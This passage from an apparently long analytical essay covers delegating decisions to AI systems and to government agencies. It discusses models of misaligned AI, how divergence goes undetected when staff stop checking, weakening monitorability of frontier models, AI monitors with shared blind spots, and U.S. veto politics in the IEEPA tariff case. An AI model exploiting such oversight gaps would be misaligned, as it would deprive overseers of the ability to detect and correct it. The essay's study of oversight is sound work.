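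Fudenberg and Liang's second main result concerns which groups the designer hands over. A cautious designer delegates only in groups where about half the patients would benefit, because there the designer's own default is least reliable and restrictions protect best against a misaligned AI. As the designer accepts more risk, delegation expands to groups with more predictable outcomes, and the designer also loosens the restrictions in groups already delegated. Solving the model for their three age groups gives these cut-offs:

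| Age group | Share who would benefit | Designer delegates if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

A designer who grew steadily more suspicious would therefore withdraw the AI from one group at a time, starting with the oldest patients. This resembles the partial retreat in the spatial model.

Capability has a different effect in Fudenberg and Liang's model. Suppose half the patients in a group would benefit from treatment, and better information makes the AI twice as good at telling them apart from the rest. If the information is equally good at identifying both kinds of patient, the possible gain and the possible loss both double. Delegation is then worthwhile only if the worst case has less than half the weight, so no amount of capability can outweigh the distrust. In the spatial model, an agency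 with *b* = 6 still cancels large shocks that both sides dislike, and it can cancel more of them as its information improves. A misaligned AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model has no such common interest with the designer and uses everything it knows against them.

This is an extreme assumption. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that future work could allow partial alignment and let designers learn from experience. An earlier draft, *Friend or Foe* (2025), contrasts their approach with work on testing. In that work, if an AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, misaligned systems eventually reveal themselves or behave well to avoid detection, and the principal gets the best possible result.

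The designer must also know how much an input could reveal, which is a more practical difficulty. A more capable AI might find far more in a medical scan than the designer expected. A restriction that was tight for one version of a system could then be loose for the next, and the AI's discretion would grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

### Delegating every decision and delegating one kind

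In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should be willing to let an agent make any decision that might arise. If the two share values, the principal must totally trust the agent's beliefs. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal comes to expect that too.

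Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem also covers agents whose values may differ from the principal's. Under the theorem, the principal should delegate every decision if and only if the agent shares every preference between acts that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. They describe this condition as near-perfect alignment.

The proof shows why a single possible disagreement is enough to rule out full delegation. Suppose one possible version of the agent would approve a claim that the principal would refuse if it knew the agent's beliefs and values. The principal could then face a choice between two policies that differ only if the agent is that version, in which case one policy approves the claim and the other refuses it. If the principal delegates this choice, the agent will choose wrongly in the only case where the policies differ, so the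 principal would do better to make the choice itself.

The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that an agent indifferent between two acts has some chance of choosing either. Most importantly, it assumes that the possible acts are varied enough for someone to build policies like the two above. A ministry that uses an AI system for only one kind of claim may never face such a choice, in which case it can tolerate more disagreement.

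Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50 percent likely, while the agent will forecast either 60 or 40 percent. The principal believes the agent is far too cautious, and so takes 60 to mean certain rain and 40 to mean none. They would disagree about some bets, because the agent would turn down poor odds even when the principal was sure of winning. Yet the principal never does worse by letting the agent decide, whatever the odds. In the conference proceedings version, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) specify that the disagreement is about beliefs rather than values.

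Another of their examples weighs better knowledge against different values. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two incorrect numbers before deciding. If he shared Alice's values and decided for her, she would get about 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value the contents at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, so he sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when he should open it. Alice then gets about 1.92 on average and should decide for herself. Bob's knowledge adds 0.33 to her average and his different values subtract 0.42, so a slightly better-informed Bob could reverse the result.

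Capability can also give an agent access to better decisions, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In their example, Alice can open three boxes worth 0.67 on average if she chooses well, while Bob can open those and two better ones, for an average of 1.9. Alice would still gain by delegating if Bob charged her a fee of 1. But reach can make things worse, since the extra options may include more harmful ones.

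Growing capability can justify delegating more kinds of decision, but it cannot by itself justify delegating all of them. That limit may not restrain a principal much in practice. A ministry could delegate decisions on one kind of claim after another, each for good reasons, until its staff decided almost nothing, without ever having judged the system fit to decide everything. By judging each kind separately, the ministry would also overlook any skill that staff lost in one area but needed in another.

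### When each prediction follows

These models show what would have to happen for each prediction to come true, but they do not establish whether *b* rises with *R*, or how fast.

Delegation retreats if divergence (*b*) grows by more than uncertainty (*R*) does. This is more likely once an AI system already has nearly all the information that matters in a task, because *R* then has little room to grow while *b* can still rise. It is also more likely if the ministry's own staff learn from the system. If the ministry fears that the system might use all of its information against the ministry, greater capability may not be reassuring at all.

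Delegation grows if AI keeps finding things that people cannot see, or if more capable systems replace less capable ones faster than they diverge. A ratchet also needs something that keeps *R* high or prevents the ministry from lowering the limit.

Delegation becomes unstable if capability and distrust grow at different times. Suppose a new version of a system doubles *R* at once, and *b* doubles a year later. If *R* starts at 10 and *b* at 6, the best limit rises from 4 to 14 and then drops to 8. If the same thing happens again, the limit rises to 28 and drops to 16. Discretion has quadrupled over the whole period, but someone who looked only at the cuts would find two retreats of more than 40 percent each.

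## Whether principals notice that an agent has diverged

A principal can react only to the divergence it perceives. In most of the calculations so far, the ministry knew *b* and cut the AI system's discretion once cutting was worthwhile. A ministry that believes *b* is 2 when it is 6 sees no reason to cut discretion, and it may hold that belief for a long time.

### How good results can hide a mistake

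With *R* = 10, a ministry that makes this mistake sets its limit at 8 and loses 25.3 on average. It would lose 21.6 at the best limit and 33.3 without the system. Even though the system diverges three times as much as the ministry thinks, using it still cuts the ministry's average loss by about a quarter.

Whether the ministry notices depends on what it compares these results with. The loss of 25.3 should surprise it, since it expected 3.5, but only if it recorded that forecast. It can more easily compare the results with those from before the system arrived, which makes the system look like a success. With the limit still at 8, divergence could reach about 7 before the ministry did worse than with no system. If its own staff had meanwhile become less familiar with the work, raising *R* from 10 to 14, divergence could reach almost 11 before the system did worse than the remaining staff would.

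A ministry that measured outcomes exactly would soon find its mistake. In the example, the system produces an outcome of 6 in three cases out of five, while the ministry expected 2 in four cases out of five. Real outcomes are harder to measure. Suppose an auditor can judge how far each decision departs from what the ministry wanted, but with a typical error of 10 in either direction. The true average is 4.4, and the ministry expected 1.6. In a random sample of 100 claims, the auditor's errors would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1 in the average, so the auditor would usually detect the gap of 2.8. But someone has to order the audit, and there is little reason to do so when results are good.

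Principals can also distrust an agent too much. The table shows the ministry's loss for each combination of belief and truth.

| What the ministry believes | Limit it sets | Loss if *b* is really 2 | Loss if *b* is really 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* is 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| *b* is 6 | 4 | 8.8 | 21.6 |

Misplaced distrust adds 5.3 to the ministry's loss, compared with 3.7 for misplaced trust. It may also last longer, because a ministry that has taken a task back sees no new decisions by the system and may never learn that the system was better than it thought. A retreat caused by a false alarm could therefore be as hard to reverse as any ratchet toward more delegation.

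### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can find out what agencies are doing. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Examples in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, all of which take time and money. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and waits for someone to complain.

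McCubbins and Schwartz were answering the charge that Congress neglects oversight. They argued that relying on alarms is more efficient for Congress than patrolling, so a passive Congress hasn't necessarily given up its responsibility (Cameron and Gordon 2021, *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*). Alarms may also work before anyone sounds one, because officials who expect complaints have a reason to avoid causing them.

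A lack of intervention is hard to interpret. A legislature that almost never overrules an agency may control it so well that it doesn't need to, or it may have no control and no idea what the agency is doing. Wikisum's *Bureaucratic discretion or Congressional control*, a student summary of a 1983 article by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, says that an independent agency and one that Congress dominates usually look the same from outside because officials anticipate how Congress would react. Weingast and Moran thought that Congress was in control, and used the Federal Trade Commission in the 1970s as their example.

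Scholars have often assumed an answer to whether principals notice divergence. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two groups of these scholars. One assumes that bureaucrats use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concludes that delegating amounts to abdicating. The other points to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough.

How an agency responds to its principal is better evidence of control than how often the principal intervenes. *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight hearings influence agencies because Congress implicitly threatens to punish those that do not change. If Congress could not carry out the threat, a lack of interventions would be weak evidence of control. Hall and Miler (2008) add that legislators must occasionally intervene in person for the procedures to work at all. A few interventions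 that visibly changed an agency's conduct are therefore better evidence of control than a long silence. It also helps to check whether the agency follows when the principal changes its mind.

Software can fail that last test, as Australia's did when the law on job seekers' payments changed. A simple program does not anticipate a hearing or fear a smaller budget. Its managers and supplier might, but only if they are paying attention to it. If theories of oversight carry over to AI, silence should therefore be weaker evidence of control when software decides than when officials do.

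### Who raises the alarm when software decides

Cameron and Gordon use the term "sentinels" for people who raise alarms, and sort them by motive. A neutral conduit reports whatever it knows, as a good newspaper or a scientific expert might. An interested party wants the same policy whatever the facts are. A challenger gains whenever the person in office looks bad. Cameron and Gordon write about voters and politicians, so applying their categories to AI extends their argument.

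Cameron and Gordon draw on the economist Canice Prendergast's work on agencies whose clients complain when they are refused something but not when they are granted it, whether or not the decision was right. A ministry that relies on complaints from benefit claimants will therefore hear about benefits that were wrongly refused but not about those that were wrongly granted.

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 50 claims a month and wrongly approves another 50, and that the only complaints come from half of the people it wrongly refuses. The ministry receives 25 complaints about 100 errors. The supplier then makes the system more lenient, so that it wrongly refuses 10 claims a month and wrongly approves 150. Complaints fall to 5 while errors rise to 160, and the ministry would probably think the system had improved.

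Even people harmed by a system may not be able to tell that it is at fault. A claimant knows that her payment has stopped, but she may not know that software stopped it, which facts it relied on, or how it handled similar claims. A fault that costs thousands of people a few dollars each is almost invisible from any single case. A case worker who handled hundreds of claims might have spotted the pattern, but automation can remove that safeguard by replacing case workers with software.

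Challengers have stronger motives to raise an alarm. A rival supplier would gain from exposing faults in the ministry's system, though it will rarely have access to the decisions. Its alarm would also tend to lead to a replacement system, since the rival wants the contract. Opposition politicians have a strong motive to embarrass the minister who bought the system. But Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's alarm is useful to voters only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake. To check an alarm about a refused claim that easily, voters would need a record of what the system decided and on what grounds.

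Sentinels can also raise too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American appeals courts, where a judge who disagrees with two colleagues can alert the Supreme Court by writing a dissent. A judge with extreme views dissents so often that the Supreme Court may stop taking notice. Similarly, if an office received an appeal against almost every refusal, the appeals would no longer help it tell bad refusals from good ones.

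Their formal model also helps explain why principals can learn so little from good results. In it, a skilled official always makes the right decision, while an unskilled one does so with some probability *q*. Suppose a voter thinks an official is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and *q* is 0.9. After seeing one correct decision, the voter should put the chance that the official is skilled at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53 percent. Seeing one mistake would lower it to zero. The model concerns skill, but the same logic applies to divergence whenever a divergent system still handles most cases as the ministry would like. The ministry can then learn almost entirely from failures, and it learns very little if it doesn't hear about them.

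### How people react once they know

A survey experiment by Wuttke and colleagues in the United Kingdom provides some evidence on public reactions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, an online panel. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. They dropped three people who failed both attention checks.

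Each person read three short descriptions of government at work, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, in random order. For each subject, Wuttke and colleagues randomly chose one of five versions. In the first, people did the work, with the usual delays and inconsistencies. In the second, AI handled it, and the text mentioned only benefits, such as faster or more consistent decisions. The other three versions repeated those benefits and then added a serious problem:

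- Dependency: human expertise had faded. In the tax version, the office had laid off many auditors, those who remained could not trace a systematic error, and going back to human checks was hardly possible.
- Contestability: challenging the AI's decisions was very difficult. In the tax version, the remaining staff mostly approved its assessments without reading them, and AI carried out the first review of any objection.
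- Assessability: nobody outside the developer knew how the AI reached its decisions, and the developer refused to explain.

After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that citizens were losing control, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
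| AI, with dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits alone raised trust by half a point, but also raised the sense of lost control by about a third of a point. Each problem then lowered trust to about half a point below its level in the human version. The problems' effect on the sense of lost control was much larger, between 0.84 and 0.89 standard deviations.

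Wuttke and colleagues also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. In the human version, 45.4 percent wanted more. In the version with only benefits, 23 percent did. When the text described one of the problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted less. (The paper also prints 45.4 percent as the share of people in the human version who felt a lack of control, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

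The drop from 45.4 to 23 percent may have occurred because many people in the second group, who had just read about a government that already used AI for the task, felt that it now used enough. Wuttke and colleagues interpret the drop this way too. It doesn't mean that success made people want a retreat.

They call the larger pattern "failure by success". Early efficiency gains make AI popular and lead governments to use it more widely. Wider use then makes people aware of the dependence and opacity that come with it, and trust falls. The experiment supports the last step, since people reacted badly once they knew. But it doesn't follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that the earlier steps lead to the last.

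More importantly for predicting retreat, participants in the experiment read that a system was opaque or that nobody could correct it, and in some versions that experts were warning about it. Outside the experiment, people would first have to find this out, and the system's early success might stop them from looking.

The comparison also lacked a version in which human officials failed as badly as the AI did, so some of the lost trust may be a reaction to bad government of any kind. The welfare results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In that area alone, neither dependency nor poor contestability reduced trust by a statistically significant amount, although all three problems clearly increased the sense of lost control.

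The experiment measured attitudes, and no participant could withdraw a system. Voters who want less AI are several links in the chain of delegation away from the officials who could. The dependency version even describes a government that could hardly go back if it wanted to.

### A quieter public record

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that principals may never notice that an agent has diverged. On this account, rulers lose control gradually, and rarely in a sudden coup. They keep the formal right to decide while the people who handle their paperwork gain the practical power.

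Niu takes the mechanism from Chinese imperial history. Zhao Gao, a chief minister under the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became too afraid to contradict him. Under the Tang, court eunuchs began as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, power moved to those who drafted decisions for the emperor to approve. AI systems now do similar work when they select documents, summarise them and draft a recommendation.

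Principals face what Niu calls a verification gap. Approving a polished draft takes a moment, while reconstructing the evidence behind it may take hours. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that checking a claim takes one unit of effort and always catches any error, and that each uncorrected error does 20 units of harm. If the software gets one claim in ten wrong, a check prevents two units of harm on average, so staff should check every claim. If a better version gets only one claim in fifty wrong, a check prevents 0.4 units on average, so staff should approve claims without checking.

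In 1,000 claims, the worse version makes 100 errors and the staff catch all of them, while the better version makes 20 and they catch none. The ministry still gains from the better version, because it suffers 400 units of harm instead of spending 1,000 units of effort. But if the better version later began to diverge, nobody would be checking the claims that could show it.

Niu expects efficient digital administrations to absorb failures in this way, so that fewer become public. To test this, Niu used data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured visibility by whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures, contained any incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable was the previous year's score on a United Nations index of how advanced a government's online services are. The regression compared each country with itself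 over time and allowed for a general trend.

A rise of 0.1 in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident. That estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. A second method gave a result significant at the 5 percent level, but it used only six of the ten countries because it leaves out those where the outcome never changed. The index did not predict the number of incidents per head.

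This is weak evidence for the argument. The index measures online services, which a government can run without any AI, and the database covers failures by private companies as well as by governments. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. Niu presents the analysis as a plausibility check, not as an estimate of how safe any country's AI is.

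Niu also concedes that a government that prevents failures and one that hides them leave the same clean record. This is Weingast and Moran's problem, with the public in the position of Congress. Niu leans towards concealment as the explanation and cites welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, two highly digitised states where harm built up for a long time before it caused a political crisis. But those cases are known because the harm eventually became public, so they show that a clean record can be misleading, not how often it is.

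Niu's remedies would make failures easier to find. A system that helps decide welfare claims would log the records it used and those it left out, with a standard reason for each omission. Auditors could then look for patterns, such as a type of evidence that the system regularly omitted. Officials would have to examine the evidence before approving important decisions, and every draft would come with a written counter-argument. Niu doubts that competing firms would slow themselves down like this voluntarily, and looks to procurement standards and regulation to compel them.

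### Watching the system itself

A principal that cannot count on complaints can patrol, checking on the agent itself. How well that works depends on how much of the agent's behavior it can observe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well we can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

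In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used published research and 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. The AISI team expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's findings since then from testing frontier models before their release. Many of the properties that make these models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

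If that continues, divergence will be hardest to see in the most capable agents. If greater capability also raised *R*, a ministry would be widening the limit while knowing less about the risk. The ministry might respond by assuming the worst, but its results would not require it to.

A good case on the other side is that people can inspect software in ways they could never inspect an official. A ministry can log every claim a system handles and run the system on thousands of old claims before letting it decide a real one. It can also submit the same claim twice with only the claimant's age changed, or copy the system and let outsiders test the copy. A civil servant cannot be tested this way, and may not even know why he refused a claim. AISI's researchers likewise say developers have three chances to catch a problem, by auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating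 afterwards.

Testing copies would also help correct the mistaken distrust described earlier. A ministry that had taken its claims work back could keep testing the system on old cases, without putting any claimant at risk, and restore the system's discretion once it found that *b* was really 2.

These advantages are greatest for simple systems. Software that applies fixed criteria gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, so anyone with the criteria can check the answer. AISI's findings concern frontier models, which increasingly work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. AISI cautions that many techniques for monitoring such models are new and have poorly understood limits.

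Tests also need someone who knows the right answer. A ministry that has lost its experienced staff can still compare the system's decisions with old ones, but it may not be able to judge new kinds of claim. The supplier has to allow the tests, and allow more whenever it changes the system. Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and a busy system produces far more than any staff could read.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text in which it plans them. This could make constant police patrols practical for the first time. But the principal has then delegated part of its oversight, so it must also assess how far the monitor diverges. A monitor and an agent built by the same supplier from similar data might well share blind spots.

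If monitoring were easier, the ministry would delegate slightly more at a known *b*, because difficulty supervising is a reason to delegate less. It would also have an earlier chance to cut back if *b* rose.

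## Whether the law lets a delegator take power back

A principal that notices divergence in time may still be unable to act on it. In the spatial model, the legislature sets the limit *d* on its own and can lower it at any time. The U.S. Congress often can't, because the President can veto a law that reduces presidential power.

### How a veto protects delegated power

Suppose Congress wants to let the President set import duties. If everyone votes, the bill needs 218 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives and 51 of the 100 senators. The President has little reason to refuse more power and signs it. Some years later, majorities in both chambers regret the law and pass a bill to repeal it, which the President vetoes. Congress can override the veto only with two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the President keeps the power if 146 representatives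 or 34 senators vote against the override.

The retrieval problem is the difficulty of taking back power when its holder can block the law that would remove it. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the national emergency that Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two thirds it needed.

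Diedrich (2026), in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, points out that the problem arises only when the agent, or someone who controls the agent, also holds the veto. Delegating to a cabinet secretary is almost as risky for Congress as delegating to the President, who can dismiss the secretary at will. The risk is smaller with an agency whose heads the President can't easily dismiss, because he has less reason to protect its powers. When Diedrich wrote, though, the Supreme Court seemed likely to let Presidents dismiss most of these officials too. Congress doesn't face this problem when it delegates to courts, states, private parties or its own budget office. It would still need the President's signature or two thirds of each chamber to repeal the law, but the President would not be defending his own power.

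### How far an agency can drift

A veto can also protect what an agency does with power it already holds, which allows more bureaucratic drift. How far the agency can drift depends on who must agree to correct it.

Suppose the strictness of factory safety rules is measured on a scale. The typical House member wants 2, the typical senator wants 4 and the President wants 9. Congress passes a law meant to produce 4, but the agency that enforces it wants 8.

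If majorities in the two chambers could correct the agency by themselves, it could set policy anywhere from 2 to 4 without being overruled. Within that range, the House would oppose making the rules stricter and the Senate would oppose loosening them. Above 4, both would agree to loosen them, so the agency would stop at 4, as the law intended.

If the President can veto bills and prefers strict rules, Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to loosen them. Suppose the House has its two thirds, but the 67th senator wants a policy of 6. That senator would vote to loosen a policy of 8 but not a policy of 6. The agency can therefore settle at 6, even though majorities in both chambers want looser rules. If Congress could not override a veto, the agency could set the policy at 8.

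The agency's room to drift can change without anyone amending the law. If an election replaced the 67th senator with one who wanted 7, the agency could move up to 7. A court could still stop it if the law forbade rules that strict, but a loosely written law might not forbid them.

### Volden's model of delegation under a veto

Epstein and O'Halloran argued that adding a presidential veto to their theory would not change its predictions about when Congress delegates more or less. Craig Volden's *A formal model of the politics of delegation in a separation of powers system* (2002) reached the opposite conclusion, according to the student notes on Wikisum. Volden pointed out that when government moves from unified to divided control, the executive will fight to keep powers it received earlier, especially if it wants the same things as the bureaucracy. The amount delegated therefore depends on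 how much power the agent already has and on what everyone wants.

We can see this by adding a veto to the earlier spatial model, with *R* = 10. Suppose Congress delegates when *b* is 2, so it sets the limit at 8. A new President then takes office and appoints officials who share his aims, which raises *b* to 6. Congress wants to cut the limit to 4, but the President vetoes the cut, so the limit stays at 8. If Congress had instead delegated nothing before he took office, it would offer him a limit of 4, and he would sign because 4 is better for him than nothing.

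The limit is thus 8 in one case and 4 in the other, even though the Congress, the President and the divergence between them are the same. This is a ratchet in the strict sense, because the present level of delegation depends on past delegation. It may also explain why studies of divided government have reached mixed results. A researcher who counts only new laws will see Congress giving little discretion to Presidents it distrusts, but will miss the broad powers from earlier Congresses that those Presidents still use.

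But a legal ratchet can reduce how much a legislature delegates at first, if the legislature foresees that it won't be able to cut back later. Suppose Congress expects one period with *b* = 2 and a second with *b* = 6, and knows that it can never change the limit. Its best choice is then about 6.2 instead of 8. Over both periods it would lose 27.2, compared with 28.8 if it had set the limit at 8 and 25.1 if it could have set a new limit each period.

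### The tariff case

The difficulty of taking back delegated power came up before the Supreme Court in November 2025, in two cases about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This 1977 law lets the President "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. The rate on most Chinese goods peaked at 145 percent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued, arguing that IEEPA didn't authorise any tariffs.

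At the hearing on 5 November, the government's lawyer argued that if Congress disliked what the President was doing, it could amend the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that, in practice, Congress could not get the power back. Diedrich quotes him as calling this a "one-way ratchet" that keeps adding to the executive's power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same concern. According to SCOTUSblog, both ideas came from a brief by the law professor Vikram Amar and the former congressman Mickey Edwards, and appeared in no other brief in the case. Amar had written in 1996 that the President both receives delegated power and takes part in deciding whether Congress can recover it.

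The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress delegates its power over tariffs explicitly and with strict limits. IEEPA mentions neither tariffs nor duties, and no earlier President had used it to impose them.

The six disagreed about how to read such laws. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authority in a law before using an extraordinary power. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough.

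Gorsuch's separate opinion uses the retrieval problem to justify the doctrine. He compares executive officials, as agents of Congress, with agents in private law. English and American courts used to read a power of attorney strictly. In an English case of 1827, an agent with general authority over a man's affairs had accepted debts in his name, and the court ruled that he needed express permission to do so. Gorsuch argues that Congress needs this protection even more than a private principal does. When a private agent oversteps, the principal can withdraw the agent's authority for the future. But once a court reads a doubtful law as granting power to the President, Congress may find that power "almost impossible" to retrieve. Gorsuch adds that a later President could use the same power for different ends, such as taxing imported petrol cars to fight climate change.

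Barrett joined the ruling but rejected part of this argument, despite her questions at the hearing. She thinks judges should look for the most natural reading of a law in its context, even if they would prefer Congress to make the big decisions. If the Constitution lets Congress give a power away, she asks, "who are we to get in the way?" The objection seems strong where Congress has clearly chosen to delegate. But where the wording is doubtful, it is harder for Congress to correct the Court for wrongly confirming a President's power than for wrongly denying it. Congress can grant a power with ordinary majorities and a President willing to sign, but it may need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto and take one back.

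### What the administration did next

The ruling forced the government to refund importers, and monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*.

Trump turned first to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 and imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world. Tariffs under that section last only 150 days unless Congress extends them, so this one was due to end on 24 July. The administration also began to use section 301 of the act, which lets it impose tariffs on countries it finds have treated American trade unfairly. In mid-July Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on some Brazilian goods under that section. Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reported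 that new tariffs of 10 and 12.5 percent were due to take effect on most imports as the temporary one expired.

Within about five months, the President had lost one source of authority and was using others to replace most of the tariffs he had imposed under it, but he had less discretion than before. Under his reading of IEEPA, he could tax any product from any country at any rate, and change the rate the next day. Section 301 requires a finding about each country's conduct, and section 122 comes with a deadline. Judging how much power he lost therefore requires looking at both the tariff rates and the limits on how he can set them.

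### Is a court ruling a retreat?

The ruling stopped an agent from exceeding its authority. It was not a retreat by the principal, Congress, which withdrew no power. On the Court's reading, Congress had never delegated the power to impose tariffs under IEEPA, so there was nothing to take back.

In practice, the President lost a power he had used for a year. For importers, the result was much the same as if Congress had narrowed the law. It seems best to count the case as a reduction in the discretion the President actually exercised, but not as evidence that distrustful legislatures take power back. It may even be evidence of the opposite, because Congress had not ended the President's use of the power and a court had to.

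A legislature that wants to take power back also cannot rely on the courts to do it. Courts act only when someone sues, and they can narrow a law only if its wording leaves room. If IEEPA had plainly mentioned tariffs, the challengers' main argument would have failed and Congress would have needed a two-thirds majority to take the power back. The ruling increased the Court's authority but did not make it easier for Congress to do so in future. The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Prof. Jack Goldsmith (Harvard) on the Tariff Decision* (2026) quotes Goldsmith's view that the ruling was "an extraordinary affirmation of the Supreme Court's power".

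### How serious the problem is

Diedrich cites a post by the law professor Josh Blackman, *The Tariff Case and Veto Overrides*, as playing down the concern that delegated power is hard to take back. There are several reasons to think the simple vote count exaggerates this concern.

Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so a new grant of power normally needs 60 senators instead of 51. This narrows the gap between that number and the 67 needed to override a veto from 16 votes to seven. The gap in the House is still 72 votes.

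Presidents also change, and a new President has little reason to defend powers that his predecessor's officials used in ways he dislikes. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel new agency rules, but the President can veto the cancellation, so it works mainly against rules issued at the end of one administration, if the next President is willing to sign. Governments have sometimes abolished whole agencies.

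Congress has other ways to put pressure on the President, as Gorsuch concedes. It can refuse to fund what he wants to do, or offer him something he wants in exchange for his signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a guide for legislators, quotes the legal scholar Curtis Bradley's view that Congress has developed "a host of formal and informal workarounds".

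Another argument is that the difficulty of passing laws in Congress is one reason to delegate, as well as an obstacle to taking power back. The effects of a fixed law can change as the world does, and a legislature that needs large majorities may be unable to update it. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) uses a formal model to show that combining such a legislature with an independent agency can keep policy closer to what people want.

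These points show that delegation can be reversed, but they matter less for some powers than for others. A new President may gladly give up an environmental power that his party opposes. He is much less likely to give up a power over tariffs or emergencies, which any President can use for his own purposes. The broadest and most flexible powers are therefore probably the hardest to take back.

### The legislative veto and its loss

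For half a century, Congress largely solved the problem with the legislative veto, a clause that let Congress, one chamber, or even a committee cancel a particular use of a delegated power without the President's agreement. The Congressional Research Service dates the first one to 1932. President Herbert Hoover wanted broad authority to reorganise the government, and offered Congress the right to reject his plans in return. The veto helped delegation grow, because Congress could delegate more power if it could easily stop uses it didn't like. By the early 1980s, hundreds of laws contained a legislative veto.

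The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because he was of good character and would have suffered extreme hardship. The House of Representatives then passed a resolution overturning the suspension for him and five others, as the law allowed either chamber to do, and the immigration service ordered him to leave. The Court ruled for Chadha. It held that the House had in effect changed the law, which under the Constitution required a vote of both chambers and a chance for the President to veto the result.

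In 1983 the Court struck out the legislative veto but left the delegated power standing. Congress had granted the power on the understanding that it could check how officials used it, and now the officials had the power without the check. Delegation had ratcheted up although Congress had not delegated anything new. Many other laws relied on the same kind of veto, including IEEPA, the law in the tariff case. Glassman writes in *SCOTUS, tariffs, IEEPA, and the legislative veto* that IEEPA originally let bare majorities in Congress cancel a President's individual uses of it, and argues that Congress therefore never enacted the law as it now exists.

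Congress kept writing legislative vetoes after the ruling. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of nearly 1,000 more by the end of 2013, although this seems to include clauses that Congress repeats every year in spending laws. The vetoes are probably unenforceable, but agencies may still obey them because the committees that approve their budgets could cut their funding the following year.

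Some people want the legislative veto back. Gorsuch's remarks on retrieving delegated power prompted a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet titled *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026). American states offer a comparison, since their constitutions differ from the federal one. At least 24 states let the legislature or part of it halt an agency's rules outside the normal lawmaking process, and 11 more have something similar, according to *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* (2023).

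### Expiry dates and renewal

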